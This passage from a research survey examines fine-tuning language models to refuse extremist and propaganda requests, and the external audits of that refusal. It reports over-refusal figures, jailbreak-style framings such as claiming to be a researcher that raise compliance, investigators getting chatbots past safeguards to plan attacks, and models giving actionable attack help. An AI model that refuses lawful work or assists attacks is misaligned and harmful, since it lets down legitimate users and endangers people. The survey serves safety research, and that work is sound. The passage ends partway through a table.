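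A reasoned refusal, which explains the problem and offers something else, has to fit the particular request, so training requires thousands of them. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own. They added an instruction to refuse to each request, checked the response with WildGuard (a model that detects refusals), and then trained the model on the response paired with the original request, without the instruction. After one attempt per request, 8,009 requests, almost 20%, had no acceptable refusal. These may well be the requests on which the model most needs training, which is a reason not to drop them. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced their number to 79.

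Jose and colleagues used a harmless treatment of the same subject as the preferred response. They started with 553 propaganda articles and 447 ordinary ones, had Llama 3.1 write the opposite version of each, and always preferred the non-propaganda version. Because both the preferred and rejected responses include human and machine writing, the model can't succeed just by telling the two apart. However, their detector labelled as propaganda 80 of 553 articles that Llama had written as non-propaganda. These appear to be the articles used for training, since the totals match. If so, up to 8% of the preferred responses may have been propagandistic, though Jose and colleagues treat the 80 as the detector's mistakes.

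A model trained this way produces less propaganda, but it doesn't learn to refuse. When asked for a one-sided article on Brexit, it writes a balanced one, perhaps without telling the user that it has changed the task. This may be the most useful response for political news, but it suits extremist material less well. The model can write a neutral account of the Lake Party, but there is no harmless way to help someone recruit members or plan an attack. The choice of training target also affects how a developer can measure success. A judge that checks for refusal phrases will count the balanced article as a failure, while a propaganda detector will pass both the article and a refusal.

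OpenAI's safe-completions combine several of these targets. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, first use SFT to teach the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. During later reinforcement learning, the model's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A fluent recruitment leaflet with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how such leaflets recruit people would get a reward of 0.6 if it scored 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness.

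Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. On requests about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The categories in the paper include hate speech but not extremism. The method looks well suited to questions about extremist movements, where a model can describe a movement's message without writing propaganda. It is less useful when the user wants finished propaganda, because the text itself is harmful.

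### Why lawful requests go in as well

If every training example about the Lake Party ends in a refusal, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything about the party, or everything about leaflets. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless parts of a harmful request "refusal triggers". They may be as ordinary as a polite opening or a mention of making a video.

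To test the idea, Xue and colleagues took harmful training requests, removed the harmful part and kept as much of the rest as they could. Before training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything declined 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After SFT on refusals alone, it declined all of them.

The remedy is to add lawful requests with helpful answers, and to weight the two parts of the loss:

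L = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on lawful requests with answers)

With α at 0.2, the model still refused 71% of the cleaned requests. The choice of lawful examples mattered a great deal. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from a public dataset with 248 requests made by cleaning the harmful ones.

| Llama 3 version, % | Before training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
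|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses lawful requests that look harmful | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refuses school maths problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Fulfils harmful requests (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

Training on the matched examples gave far better results on the lawful requests and modestly reduced safety, but the model still refused more than half of the lawful requests that looked harmful. The judge only searched for typical refusal phrases, so all these figures are approximate.

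López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar result in a field closer to extremism. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering ordinary political questions. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for the targeted requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests containing alarming words, from 2% to 74%.

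They then made pairs of requests on the same topic that differed in intent, and added about 5,000 of the lawful requests to the training data. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of lawful requests fell from 33% to 4%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 92% to 88%. The model therefore answered about 443 more lawful requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. It seems worthwhile for campaign rhetoric, but a developer might reject it for attack planning.

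For the lawful examples, López-Ávila and colleagues used a loss that penalises any change from the original model's probabilities, so that training on refusals would disturb its other answers as little as possible. Using the model's own answers also helped. In one comparison, replacing answers from an outside dataset with verified ones from the model cut refusals on XSTest from 15% to 5%.

An extremist dataset therefore needs a similar but lawful request for most of its harmful ones. The developer could pair the request for a Lake Party leaflet with a historian's question about why the party appeals to people, a court's request for a translation and a moderator's request to classify the text. The results so far suggest that a few hundred close matches help more than thousands of unrelated questions, though nobody has yet shown this for terrorist content.

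### Other uses of the same material

A developer can also train on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a request and producing a word. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, a 2025 paper, restricts training to a small subspace built with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. The trained model consistently declined harmful requests in the paper's examples, but some of its refusals changed the subject or expressed confusion, which would not help a researcher with a legitimate question. Instead of retraining the model this way, *ALTSTEER* adjusts its internal activity while it is answering, and aims to keep the refusal but make it more constructive. Labelled extremist and lawful requests could help locate the relevant features for either approach.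 Both are still research methods, and neither paper focuses on extremism.

OpenAI has already used reasoning over a written policy in released models. Yuan and colleagues describe the method, deliberative alignment, as the basis for o1 and o3, and built safe-completions on it. The developer gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model with access to the policy removes the unsafe answers. The developer then trains the model on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the requests, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. Labelled extremist material can supply the requests, and its borderline cases can show where the policy is unclear. A slogan that appears in no training example might still fall under a rule the model has learned. But the rule has to define extremism, and a model that reasons carefully from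 a vague definition can still misjudge a newspaper article.

Finally, developers can use the material to train the separate filters that companies place around a chat model. López-Ávila and colleagues mention Constitutional Classifiers, a 2025 method that generates examples of permitted and restricted content to train such filters. They also show that a ready-made filter may not be enough, because the elections category in LlamaGuard-3, a widely used filter, covers false information about how elections work but not manipulative persuasion. A developer with labelled propaganda could train a filter to detect what a ready-made one misses.

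The chat model can also learn a filter's errors. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard both to approve refusals for training and to count refusals in the tests. If WildGuard systematically mistakes some kind of evasive but harmful answer for a refusal, the model can learn to give such answers, and they will be counted as refusals in the tests. A developer who uses one detector to select the training data needs a different judge, or human readers, to score the results.

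## What direct experiments have found

Two research groups have fine-tuned language models on extremist or propagandistic material and then measured what the models wrote. Abishethvarman and colleagues trained five models on XGUARD, their set of templated requests for extremist content. Harmful output fell in two of the models and rose in the other three. Jose and colleagues used three methods to train one model on pairs of news articles, and the model wrote far less propaganda with each method. The two groups used different training targets, which probably explains much of the difference in their results, though neither study can prove it.

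### Five models trained on XGUARD

Abishethvarman and colleagues first tested six open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, without any added defence. They prompted LLaMA 3 with a few examples to label each answer as extremist or not, and calculated the attack success rate (ASR) from these labels.

They then split the 3,840 requests into 60% for training, 20% for checks during training and 20% (about 768) for the final test. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they replaced the severe answers (levels 3 and 4) with a standard disclaimer and kept the milder ones.

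Researchers compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with in-context editing, which does not change the model's parameters. They placed worked examples, typically four to six, in the prompt before each test request. The examples were a mix of mild and severe, with the standard disclaimer only on the severe ones, and the model had to infer from them how to treat the new request.

| Model | ASR before | After SFT | After in-context editing |
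|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Vicuna | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Mean of the five | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the average attack success rate, but the rates for individual models changed substantially in both directions. Gemma's fell by 23 points and LLaMA 2's rose by 37. Even in the best result, DeepSeek still produced extremist content for two in three requests after fine-tuning.

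In-context editing beat SFT for every model except Gemma, and Abishethvarman and colleagues conclude that it works better. But they tested it on a sample balanced between severe and mild cases. If a model usually gives severe answers, a balanced sample contains fewer of the requests that provoke them, so the ASR can fall even if the examples in the prompt do nothing. They give no ASR for the undefended models on that sample, so the size of this effect is unknown. In-context editing also protects a model only while the developer controls the prompt, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the examples out.

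Some of the smaller changes may be noise. If each SFT figure rests on 768 test requests, the margin of error is about three points either way, more than Vicuna's two-point rise. Mistral's five-point rise is harder to attribute to the choice of test requests, although a second training run might have given a different result. The true margins are probably wider, since the requests share eight scenarios and are not independent. Three of the five SFT figures are also not exact fractions of 768, possibly because the detector labelled some answers "uncertain" and the researchers left these out.

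Supervised fine-tuning failed to reduce harmful output in three models, even on test requests that closely resembled the training data. Each request differs from 20 others in a single detail, such as the kind of speaker or the format, and 60% of all requests were in the training set, so almost every test request had a near-copy there.

LLaMA 3 had an attack success rate of 0.03 with no added defence, and Abishethvarman and colleagues report no trained version of it. LLaMA 3 judged its own answers, which may have made the rate look lower than it was, but they attribute the low rate to refusals, which are easy to recognise. The developer's existing general safety training seems to have achieved far more on these requests than fine-tuning on extremist material did for any of the other five models. Specialised data could still be useful, but a developer whose model already refuses 97% of such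 requests has much less to gain from it and could do some harm by using it.

### Why the training may have backfired

Abishethvarman and colleagues do not explain why three models got worse. The explanations below are inferences from their method and from other experiments.

The retained answers, some of them sympathetic to extremism, may explain part of LLaMA 2's result, but they cannot explain all of it if LLaMA 2 trained on its own answers. The detector had labelled 58% of those answers extremist, and replacing the severe ones with disclaimers could only lower that share. A model that copied its training targets faithfully would therefore score at most 0.58, whereas LLaMA 2 scored 0.95. Abishethvarman and colleagues do not say whether all five models instead trained on one shared set of answers. If they did, LLaMA 2 might have learned to comply from the answers of a more compliant model.

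Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing refusals, whatever the subject of the training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o mini that was fine-tuned on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, and then produced threats and sexual insults that the original model had not. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 refused more often than the other four models in the table, and it got worse by the widest margin.

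The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on assistants that can make payments, send messages and fill in web forms. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. They trained a control version of each model for the same amount of time on genuine notices only. They then tested all versions on real scams and false claims from archives.

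| Harmful actions, % | Before training | Genuine notices only | Genuine and false notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 97 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 99 | 16 |

The control examples contained nothing harmful. They showed the model doing as it was asked, and training on them made it carry out nearly every harmful request. Most of XGUARD's retained answers probably trained the model to comply in much the same way. Kanaan and colleagues studied actions rather than writing, and the protection weakened when their test left out a preliminary question about how credible the notice was. Still, their study had a control that the XGUARD experiment lacks, and without one nobody can separate the effect of the disclaimers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

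A third possibility is that the models improved but the detector missed it, since a crude detector might flag a disclaimer about terrorism for mentioning terrorism. If this had happened often, Gemma and DeepSeek should have scored worst after training, because they started with the highest ASRs and so were presumably trained on the most disclaimers, but they were the two that improved. The scoring script also complicates the results by deleting the last paragraph of each answer, where models responding to this template usually comment on the risks. If an answer were only a one-paragraph disclaimer, the detector would have no text to score.

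The answers may also have been partly gibberish. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models that responded incoherently to safety questions and of a judge that scored the results unreliably. A person could have checked for this by reading 50 of LLaMA 2's answers, but Abishethvarman and colleagues report no human review of the trained models' output.

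Across all five results, the higher a model's ASR was before training, the better the training worked. This would make sense if the most compliant models received the most disclaimers and the fewest retained answers. But some of the pattern would appear anyway, because a model that starts with an ASR of 0.97 can hardly get worse.

### What consistent refusals achieve

In general safety training, SFT does better when every harmful request is paired with a refusal, as expected if the mixed targets were the problem. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models on harmful Arabic requests with refusals and lawful requests with helpful answers. Before training, the models refused 70% to 86% of the harmful requests in a separate test set written by people. After training on the best mixture found for each model, they refused 90% to 93%. The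 researchers chose the mixtures using the same test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic, but repeat runs of the chosen mixtures gave similar results.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an even larger effect from training on harmful requests written to get round refusals. On one set of these requests, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3% for a model with eight billion parameters, and from 20% to about 1% for a smaller model. However, both models also began to refuse most of the harmless requests that were phrased like attacks.

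Neither experiment was about extremism in particular, but they make it unlikely that SFT is simply the wrong tool or that models of this size can't learn to refuse. The refusal training by López-Ávila and colleagues against political manipulation is closer in subject and supports the same conclusion. XGUARD can fairly be read as showing that one particular training recipe, with a flawed choice of targets, failed.

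### One model trained on news propaganda

Before they tried training, Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a system prompt telling it to be a factual assistant and to produce no propaganda, and then asked it for propaganda. Their detector classed 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. They conclude that users can easily override safeguards of this kind.

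That is fair for a two-sentence prompt, but a more carefully designed one might do better, as the prompt on claude.ai appears to. The 99% figure is for GPT-4o, whereas they then trained Llama 3.1 8B, so their results don't show how much better training works than an instruction on the same model.

The researchers trained on their 1,000 pairs of propagandistic and neutral articles 30 times, varying the wording of the requests for propaganda. For the test, they requested a propaganda article on each of 250 new theses, which are short summaries of the main claim in a news article. The wording of the test request was not in the training data.

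| | Before training | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles classed as propaganda, % | 77 | 28 | 14 | 10 |
| Rhetorical techniques per article | 24.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

All three methods worked, at least by these measures, but their ranking is less certain. ORPO's 10% is 25 articles and SFT's 14% is 35, a difference that could easily be chance. ORPO's lead over both other methods in reducing propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear, was statistically significant. DPO produced twice as many propaganda articles as SFT but slightly fewer techniques per article, so which of those two did better depends on the measure. The number of techniques per article also depends on the article's length, so a model that had only learned to write less would score better.

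Jose and colleagues also report 77% for Llama's earlier articles, which were on a different set of theses. If they reused that figure, the comparison before and after training covers different theses, but the drop is so large that this hardly matters.

The 10% and 14% may be the lowest rates the detector can give, because it also flagged 14% of the neutral articles that the untrained Llama wrote. After SFT or ORPO, the detector flagged articles written in response to propaganda requests about as often as those neutral ones.

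Two annotators checked 50 of the ORPO model's articles without seeing the detector's labels. One found a single propaganda article and the other found none. With so few articles checked, the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 10%. This is consistent with many of the articles the detector still flagged being false alarms.

This check mattered because the same detector had sorted the original articles for the training pairs, so the model might have learned only to pass the detector. The two readers' check makes that unlikely for ORPO. Nobody reports a similar check for SFT or DPO, so their figures depend on the detector alone.

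### What the news experiment leaves open

Partisan news differs greatly from terrorist propaganda. The sample theses concern subjects such as oil production, data privacy and the Irish border. The thesis closest to terrorism concerns American help in investigating extremist attacks in Indonesia, and it condemns the attacks. A model that has learned to write calmly about Brexit may or may not do so about a massacre, and it has not learned the coded language of armed groups.

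The preferred responses were also neutral articles, not refusals, so the experiment does not show how the trained model would respond to requests to plan an attack or find recruits.

Jose and colleagues trained only Llama 3.1, so a developer could not safely assume that ORPO would have the same effect on Mistral or Gemma. Preference methods can affect different models in opposite ways. When Zbib and colleagues applied DPO after SFT, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by between three and seven points in three models and rose by three points in a fourth, which also refused more lawful requests.

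They did not test whether someone could get around the training, or what else the model can still do. Thirty passes over 1,000 articles is a lot of repetition and could have weakened the model's writing in general, which would also make its propaganda less effective. An experiment in Hausa, a major West African language, shows how poor writing can make a model look safe. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa requests to Qwen 2.5 7B before doing any safety training of their own. Their judge, Google's Gemini, rated every response as safe but 96% of them as poor Hausa, because Qwen could barely write the language.

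Lemofouet and colleagues then trained the model with SFT, after which up to 45% of its responses to harmful requests were in at least passable Hausa. Adding DPO raised the share of poor responses back to about 95%, while the safety score stayed at 100% throughout. Jose and colleagues' annotators read 50 articles and would presumably have noticed nonsense, but they were asked to look for propaganda, so a dull or repetitive article would have passed.

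### Why the results cannot be pooled

The two experiments' percentages measure different things, so the results after SFT, 78% in one study and 14% in the other, cannot be directly compared or averaged. One measure is the mean ASR of the five XGUARD models, and the other is the share of propaganda among Llama 3.1's articles. Both happened to be 77% before training.

A calm article without insults, arguing that the Lake Party has been misunderstood and deserves support, would be level 2 on XGUARD's scale, which is sympathy for extremists. Jose and colleagues trained their detector on partisan journalism full of emotive rhetoric, so it might well class this article as acceptable. They would count a furious article about customs checks as propaganda, but Abishethvarman and colleagues would not count it as extremist. An average of the two success rates would therefore not describe performance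 on any kind of text that anyone is worried about.

Refusal rates from other studies can't simply be added to the average either, because the responses that don't count as refusals are not all propaganda. In Zbib and colleagues' study, annotators examined 44 responses that had failed to refuse a harmful request properly and found that 25 were harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe changes of subject.

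The experiments also differ in too many respects for a comparison to isolate a cause. Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, and Abishethvarman and colleagues trained neither it nor its predecessor. The XGUARD requests come from one template, while the news theses come from real articles. Every pair in the news experiment trained the same behaviour, but two nearly identical XGUARD requests could have opposite targets. This last difference is the most plausible reason for the news experiment's better result, given what consistent targets achieve elsewhere.

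This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take the five XGUARD models, pair every training request with a refusal, add a control version trained only on harmless answers, and have people read a sample of the output. The original training ran on a single graphics processor, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

### Hateful text in pretraining

A different kind of experiment adds the offensive material during pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on more hateful text is easier to make civil afterwards. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

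Li and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. A language model represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so concepts have to overlap. A concept that is rare in the training text tends to overlap more with others, so suppressing it disturbs them too. In a toy model, they found that the overlap shrank as a rare pattern became more common in the data. In OLMo, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity were about one percentage point better on average at recognising toxic text when a quarter of the pretraining text came from 4chan.

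Without any further treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. Li and colleagues then applied steering. They found the directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activity towards the harmless side while the model was writing. With steering, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text rose and then went up again, with the best results at about 10%. They report that combining 4chan text with steering gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than SFT or DPO.

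This lends some support to the idea behind training on extremist material, that a model needs to have seen something to avoid it reliably. It also suggests that removing all such text from the pretraining data could be counterproductive. But the model was very small, and toxicity here means roughly what an automatic rating service for rude comments would flag, so a polite recruitment pitch might not count. The benefit also depends on the steering, which is applied while the model runs. Anyone who downloaded such a model could skip that step, and would then have a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

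## Testing the model on requests it was not trained on

Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model on a held-out set, which is a set of examples kept out of its training. If they draw these at random from the same dataset as the training examples, the test only shows whether the model can handle similar requests, not how it responds when a user names a movement that is missing from the data, writes in another language or claims to be a novelist.

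Almost every request in the XGUARD test had a near-copy in the training data, so even a good score would have overstated the protection.

### Withholding whole groups

A stricter test withholds every example of one kind. To find out whether refusals carry over to the Lake Party, a developer removes everything about the party from the training data, trains the model on the rest and then asks it for Lake Party propaganda. On the same test requests, the developer also measures the ASR of the untrained model, and of a version whose training included other material about the party. The three rates show how much of the protection came from other movements:

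transfer = (ASR before training − ASR with the party withheld) / (ASR before training − ASR with the party included)

Suppose the untrained model fulfils 60% of the requests, the version trained without data on the party 20%, and the version trained with it 5%. The reductions are 40 and 55 percentage points, so transfer is 40/55, or 73%, and the developer can hope for some protection against movements that don't exist yet. If the version trained without the party's data fulfilled 50%, transfer would be only 18%, and each new movement would need its own labelled data.

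Withholding one movement from training tests only a single case, however many requests the test contains. Some movements are also more alike than others, so a model trained on one neo-Nazi group will probably recognise another more easily than a jihadist group. The developer therefore has to withhold one whole ideology at a time and train a new model for each. Eight ideologies require eight training runs, which is affordable for small models. The worst of the eight results deserves at least as much attention as the average.

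The same method works for languages and for formats such as songs or video scripts. To test stated purposes, the cleanest design changes only the reason the user gives for the request, so that nothing else can explain a difference in the model's responses.

Withholding several features from training at once makes the test more realistic but quickly reduces the usable data. If a developer withheld one of XGUARD's four formats, one of its five kinds of speaker and one of its eight scenarios, 2,016 requests would remain for training and only 24 would be new in all three respects. A result from 24 requests has a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points either way, so a demanding test needs requests written specifically for it, ideally by people who haven't seen the training data.

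It is also hard to be sure that anything is new to a model. Its pretraining data probably covers every well-known movement, and its original developer may have included some of them in earlier safety training. Slogans and groups that emerged after the developer stopped collecting data are the safest choice, though there will be few of them.

### How far refusals carry over

Neither of the two direct experiments left an ideology or a language out of training to test the model on it. Jose and colleagues came closer by testing with new wording and new subjects, but every test request was for a partisan news article, as in training.

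The scam experiment by Kanaan and colleagues suggests that refusals can carry over to new content but still depend on how the conversation is set up. The protection weakened without the preliminary question about credibility.

Evidence on transfer between categories of harm is harder to interpret. LLaMA 3 refused nearly all of XGUARD's requests without extra training, which might mean that general safety training carries over to extremism. But Meta, its developer, may have included extremist requests in that safety training. Xue and colleagues found that refusals also spread to harmless requests that shared some phrasing with harmful ones. If refusals depend on phrasing in this way, a model may well refuse a historian's question that quotes a known slogan, yet answer a request about a movement whose vocabulary was not in its training data.

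There is little beyond anecdotal evidence on how refusals carry over to other languages. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024, part of a US government programme, in which Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers used certain languages other than English. The government never published the study, so there are no figures for how often this happened compared with English. A test in a language withheld from training has to score the quality of the answers as well as their safety, or it will repeat the misleading result that Lemofouet and colleagues first got in Hausa.

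### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot

Outside audits of finished models are a rough substitute for a proper transfer test. The auditors write their own questions, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them, but outsiders cannot be certain of this.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release of 1 July, gives the results of a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The testers asked 27 models single questions in English, without following up or trying to get round refusals. The questions covered 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse on the testers' list. According to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*, the testers graded 2,339 responses, or about 87 per model.

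About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases, like the one Xue and colleagues used, could count both groups as refusals, giving a refusal rate of 72%.

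The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports full-refusal rates from almost 90% to below 50%, depending on the model. The average rate of usable answers, a third, includes two altered models without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If nearly all of their answers were usable, the average for the other 25 models would be about 28%.

The results by subject are the most relevant to refusal training. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Tech Against Terrorism advises developers to extend refusal training "beyond the most recognisable threats". The uneven refusal rates are probably the best outside argument for fine-tuning on extremist material, since they suggest that general safety training protects unevenly. But information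 about knives and guns has many lawful uses, and a developer may have decided to allow more of it. The pilot's results don't show whether the lower refusal rates come from a deliberate policy or a failure to generalise.

The testers also varied the stated purpose while keeping the technical content the same. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. A developer could apply this design to propaganda by training on some stated purposes and testing on others.

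### The October 2026 edition

Tech Against Terrorism published a second edition of its test on 9 October, with 627 questions and 162 models. Of the 134 models ranked, 81 gave at least one complete answer, 51 gave useful advice and two provisionally passed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the two that provisionally passed are both Anthropic's.

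The 81 account for the headline finding that three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scores below 90 out of 100. The score measures how consistently the model refuses, weighted by the severity of the subject. A high score does not guarantee a pass, since Falcon3-7B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, scored 99 but was not one of the two that passed.

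The rule for failing a model is strict, especially over a test this long. A model that gives a complete answer to one question in a thousand has a 47% chance of giving at least one over 627 questions, although only answers on mass-casualty subjects count towards failing. LBC reports that 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information, so about half of the 81 models that failed may have done so on three answers or fewer. Even one answer to a question about mass killing may be too many, but a developer who wants to know whether training helped would learn more from the rate of harmful answers than from pass or fail.

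Stated purpose again had a large effect. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026), a Czech news report, says that an average of 1.9% of standard models' answers were usable when the user declared an intention to commit an attack, and 16.9% when the user claimed to be doing safety research. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, told The National that such a model has been made "polite" rather than safe. He has a point, because anyone can claim to be a researcher, but some people who do are telling the truth, and a model earns no credit on the benchmark for helping them.

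Averages also hide the weaker models. Standard models seldom helped a declared terrorist, but 24 models gave such a user at least one complete answer.

The rate for declared terrorists fell from 17% in the July edition to 1.9% in the October edition, but the questions and the mix of models also changed, so the drop doesn't show that models improved. If the pilot's 17% includes the two altered models, they account for about seven percentage points of it.

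According to The Media Line, Tech Against Terrorism says it paid for the pilot itself and took no money from the AI providers it tested. It still has an interest in the subject, because several governments back it, it offers its benchmark to developers, and it recommends that governments and developers fund independent benchmarks, including its own. Hadley is also chief executive of QuantSpark AI. These interests don't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable. Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies on 8 October, a day before publication, which left them little time to check.

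Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, called it "a welcome benchmark" in a statement to CBS News, but wants it used as one signal among many. He also objects that some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research. One of the recommendations is that developers filter known terrorist content out of their training data. This would rule out the defence described here, which fine-tunes models on such content, unless Tech Against Terrorism means only pretraining data, as seems likely.

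### What these scores say about propaganda

Very little of the published benchmark concerns propaganda. One of its four areas is influence and psychological impact, but the July press release gives no figure for it. Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026) lists extremist propaganda and terrorist financing among the subjects of the October edition but gives no separate scores for them. LBC reports the closest result, which is that two standard open-weight models refused to explain how to radicalise someone gradually. Because the overall score is weighted by severity, a model that wrote propaganda but refused every question about weapons might still do fairly well.

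The standard version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on the October benchmark, according to CBS News. Jose and colleagues appear to have trained the same model, and before that training it wrote propaganda for 77% of their requests. The two results are compatible because a slanted article about Brexit is much milder than anything in the benchmark. But a developer who saw only the benchmark score might decide that the model needed no training against propaganda.

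Other groups have begun to test extremist content more directly. The Anti-Defamation League's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, assessed by both people and AI systems. The league found meaningful gaps between the models, with Anthropic's Claude ahead. Its index measures how well a model detects and counters antisemitic and extremist content, but a model that can rebut a conspiracy theory may still write a leaflet promoting it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark it is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The benchmark will use simulated conversations, some about the glorification of attacks, so it should come closer to testing propaganda than single questions about weapons do.

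### Persistent investigators and simulated teenagers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, ran few tests but was very persistent, nearly the opposite of Tech Against Terrorism's approach. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO released its report on 18 November.

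The investigators overcame some resistance from all four chatbots, taking less than 12 hours for each. They then combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to make plans, which the GAO judged largely viable after research, site visits and talks with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions some errors in the chatbots' answers, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date when no event was taking place. The GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which result, or how the investigators got past the safeguards.

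The companies raised several objections. Anthropic argued that the tests covered only one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. The GAO agreed. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over a web search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. This objection is serious, and the Tech Against Terrorism pilot addresses it better because its testers counted only help beyond what a search would easily find.

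OpenAI complained that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. It also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. A replay is also an easier test than a live investigation, in which the investigator adapts each request to the previous answer. Google likewise pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models.

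The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN ran the tests in November and December 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that CCDH's researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots in 18 scenarios. The simulated users were planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, their messages contained clues to a motive, such as racist or antisemitic ideas. The researchers were therefore partly testing whether a chatbot would connect a practical question with what the user had already revealed.

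Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the ten chatbots tested gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave a similar number of responses, the other nine discouraged it in about 5% of theirs on average. Meta AI helped in 97% of cases and Perplexity in all of them.

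Some of this assistance would be harmless in another context, such as the campus maps that ChatGPT supplied. Refusal training on single requests may do little here, because the last request looks ordinary when read alone. To cover such cases, a developer needs whole conversations in both the training data and the test.

### Why audits cannot isolate the training

The four audits counted different things:

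| Audit | Models | Requests | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July | 27 | Single questions in English | Usable help beyond a web search | About a third of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October | 134 ranked | 627 questions | One complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 | Three in five models |
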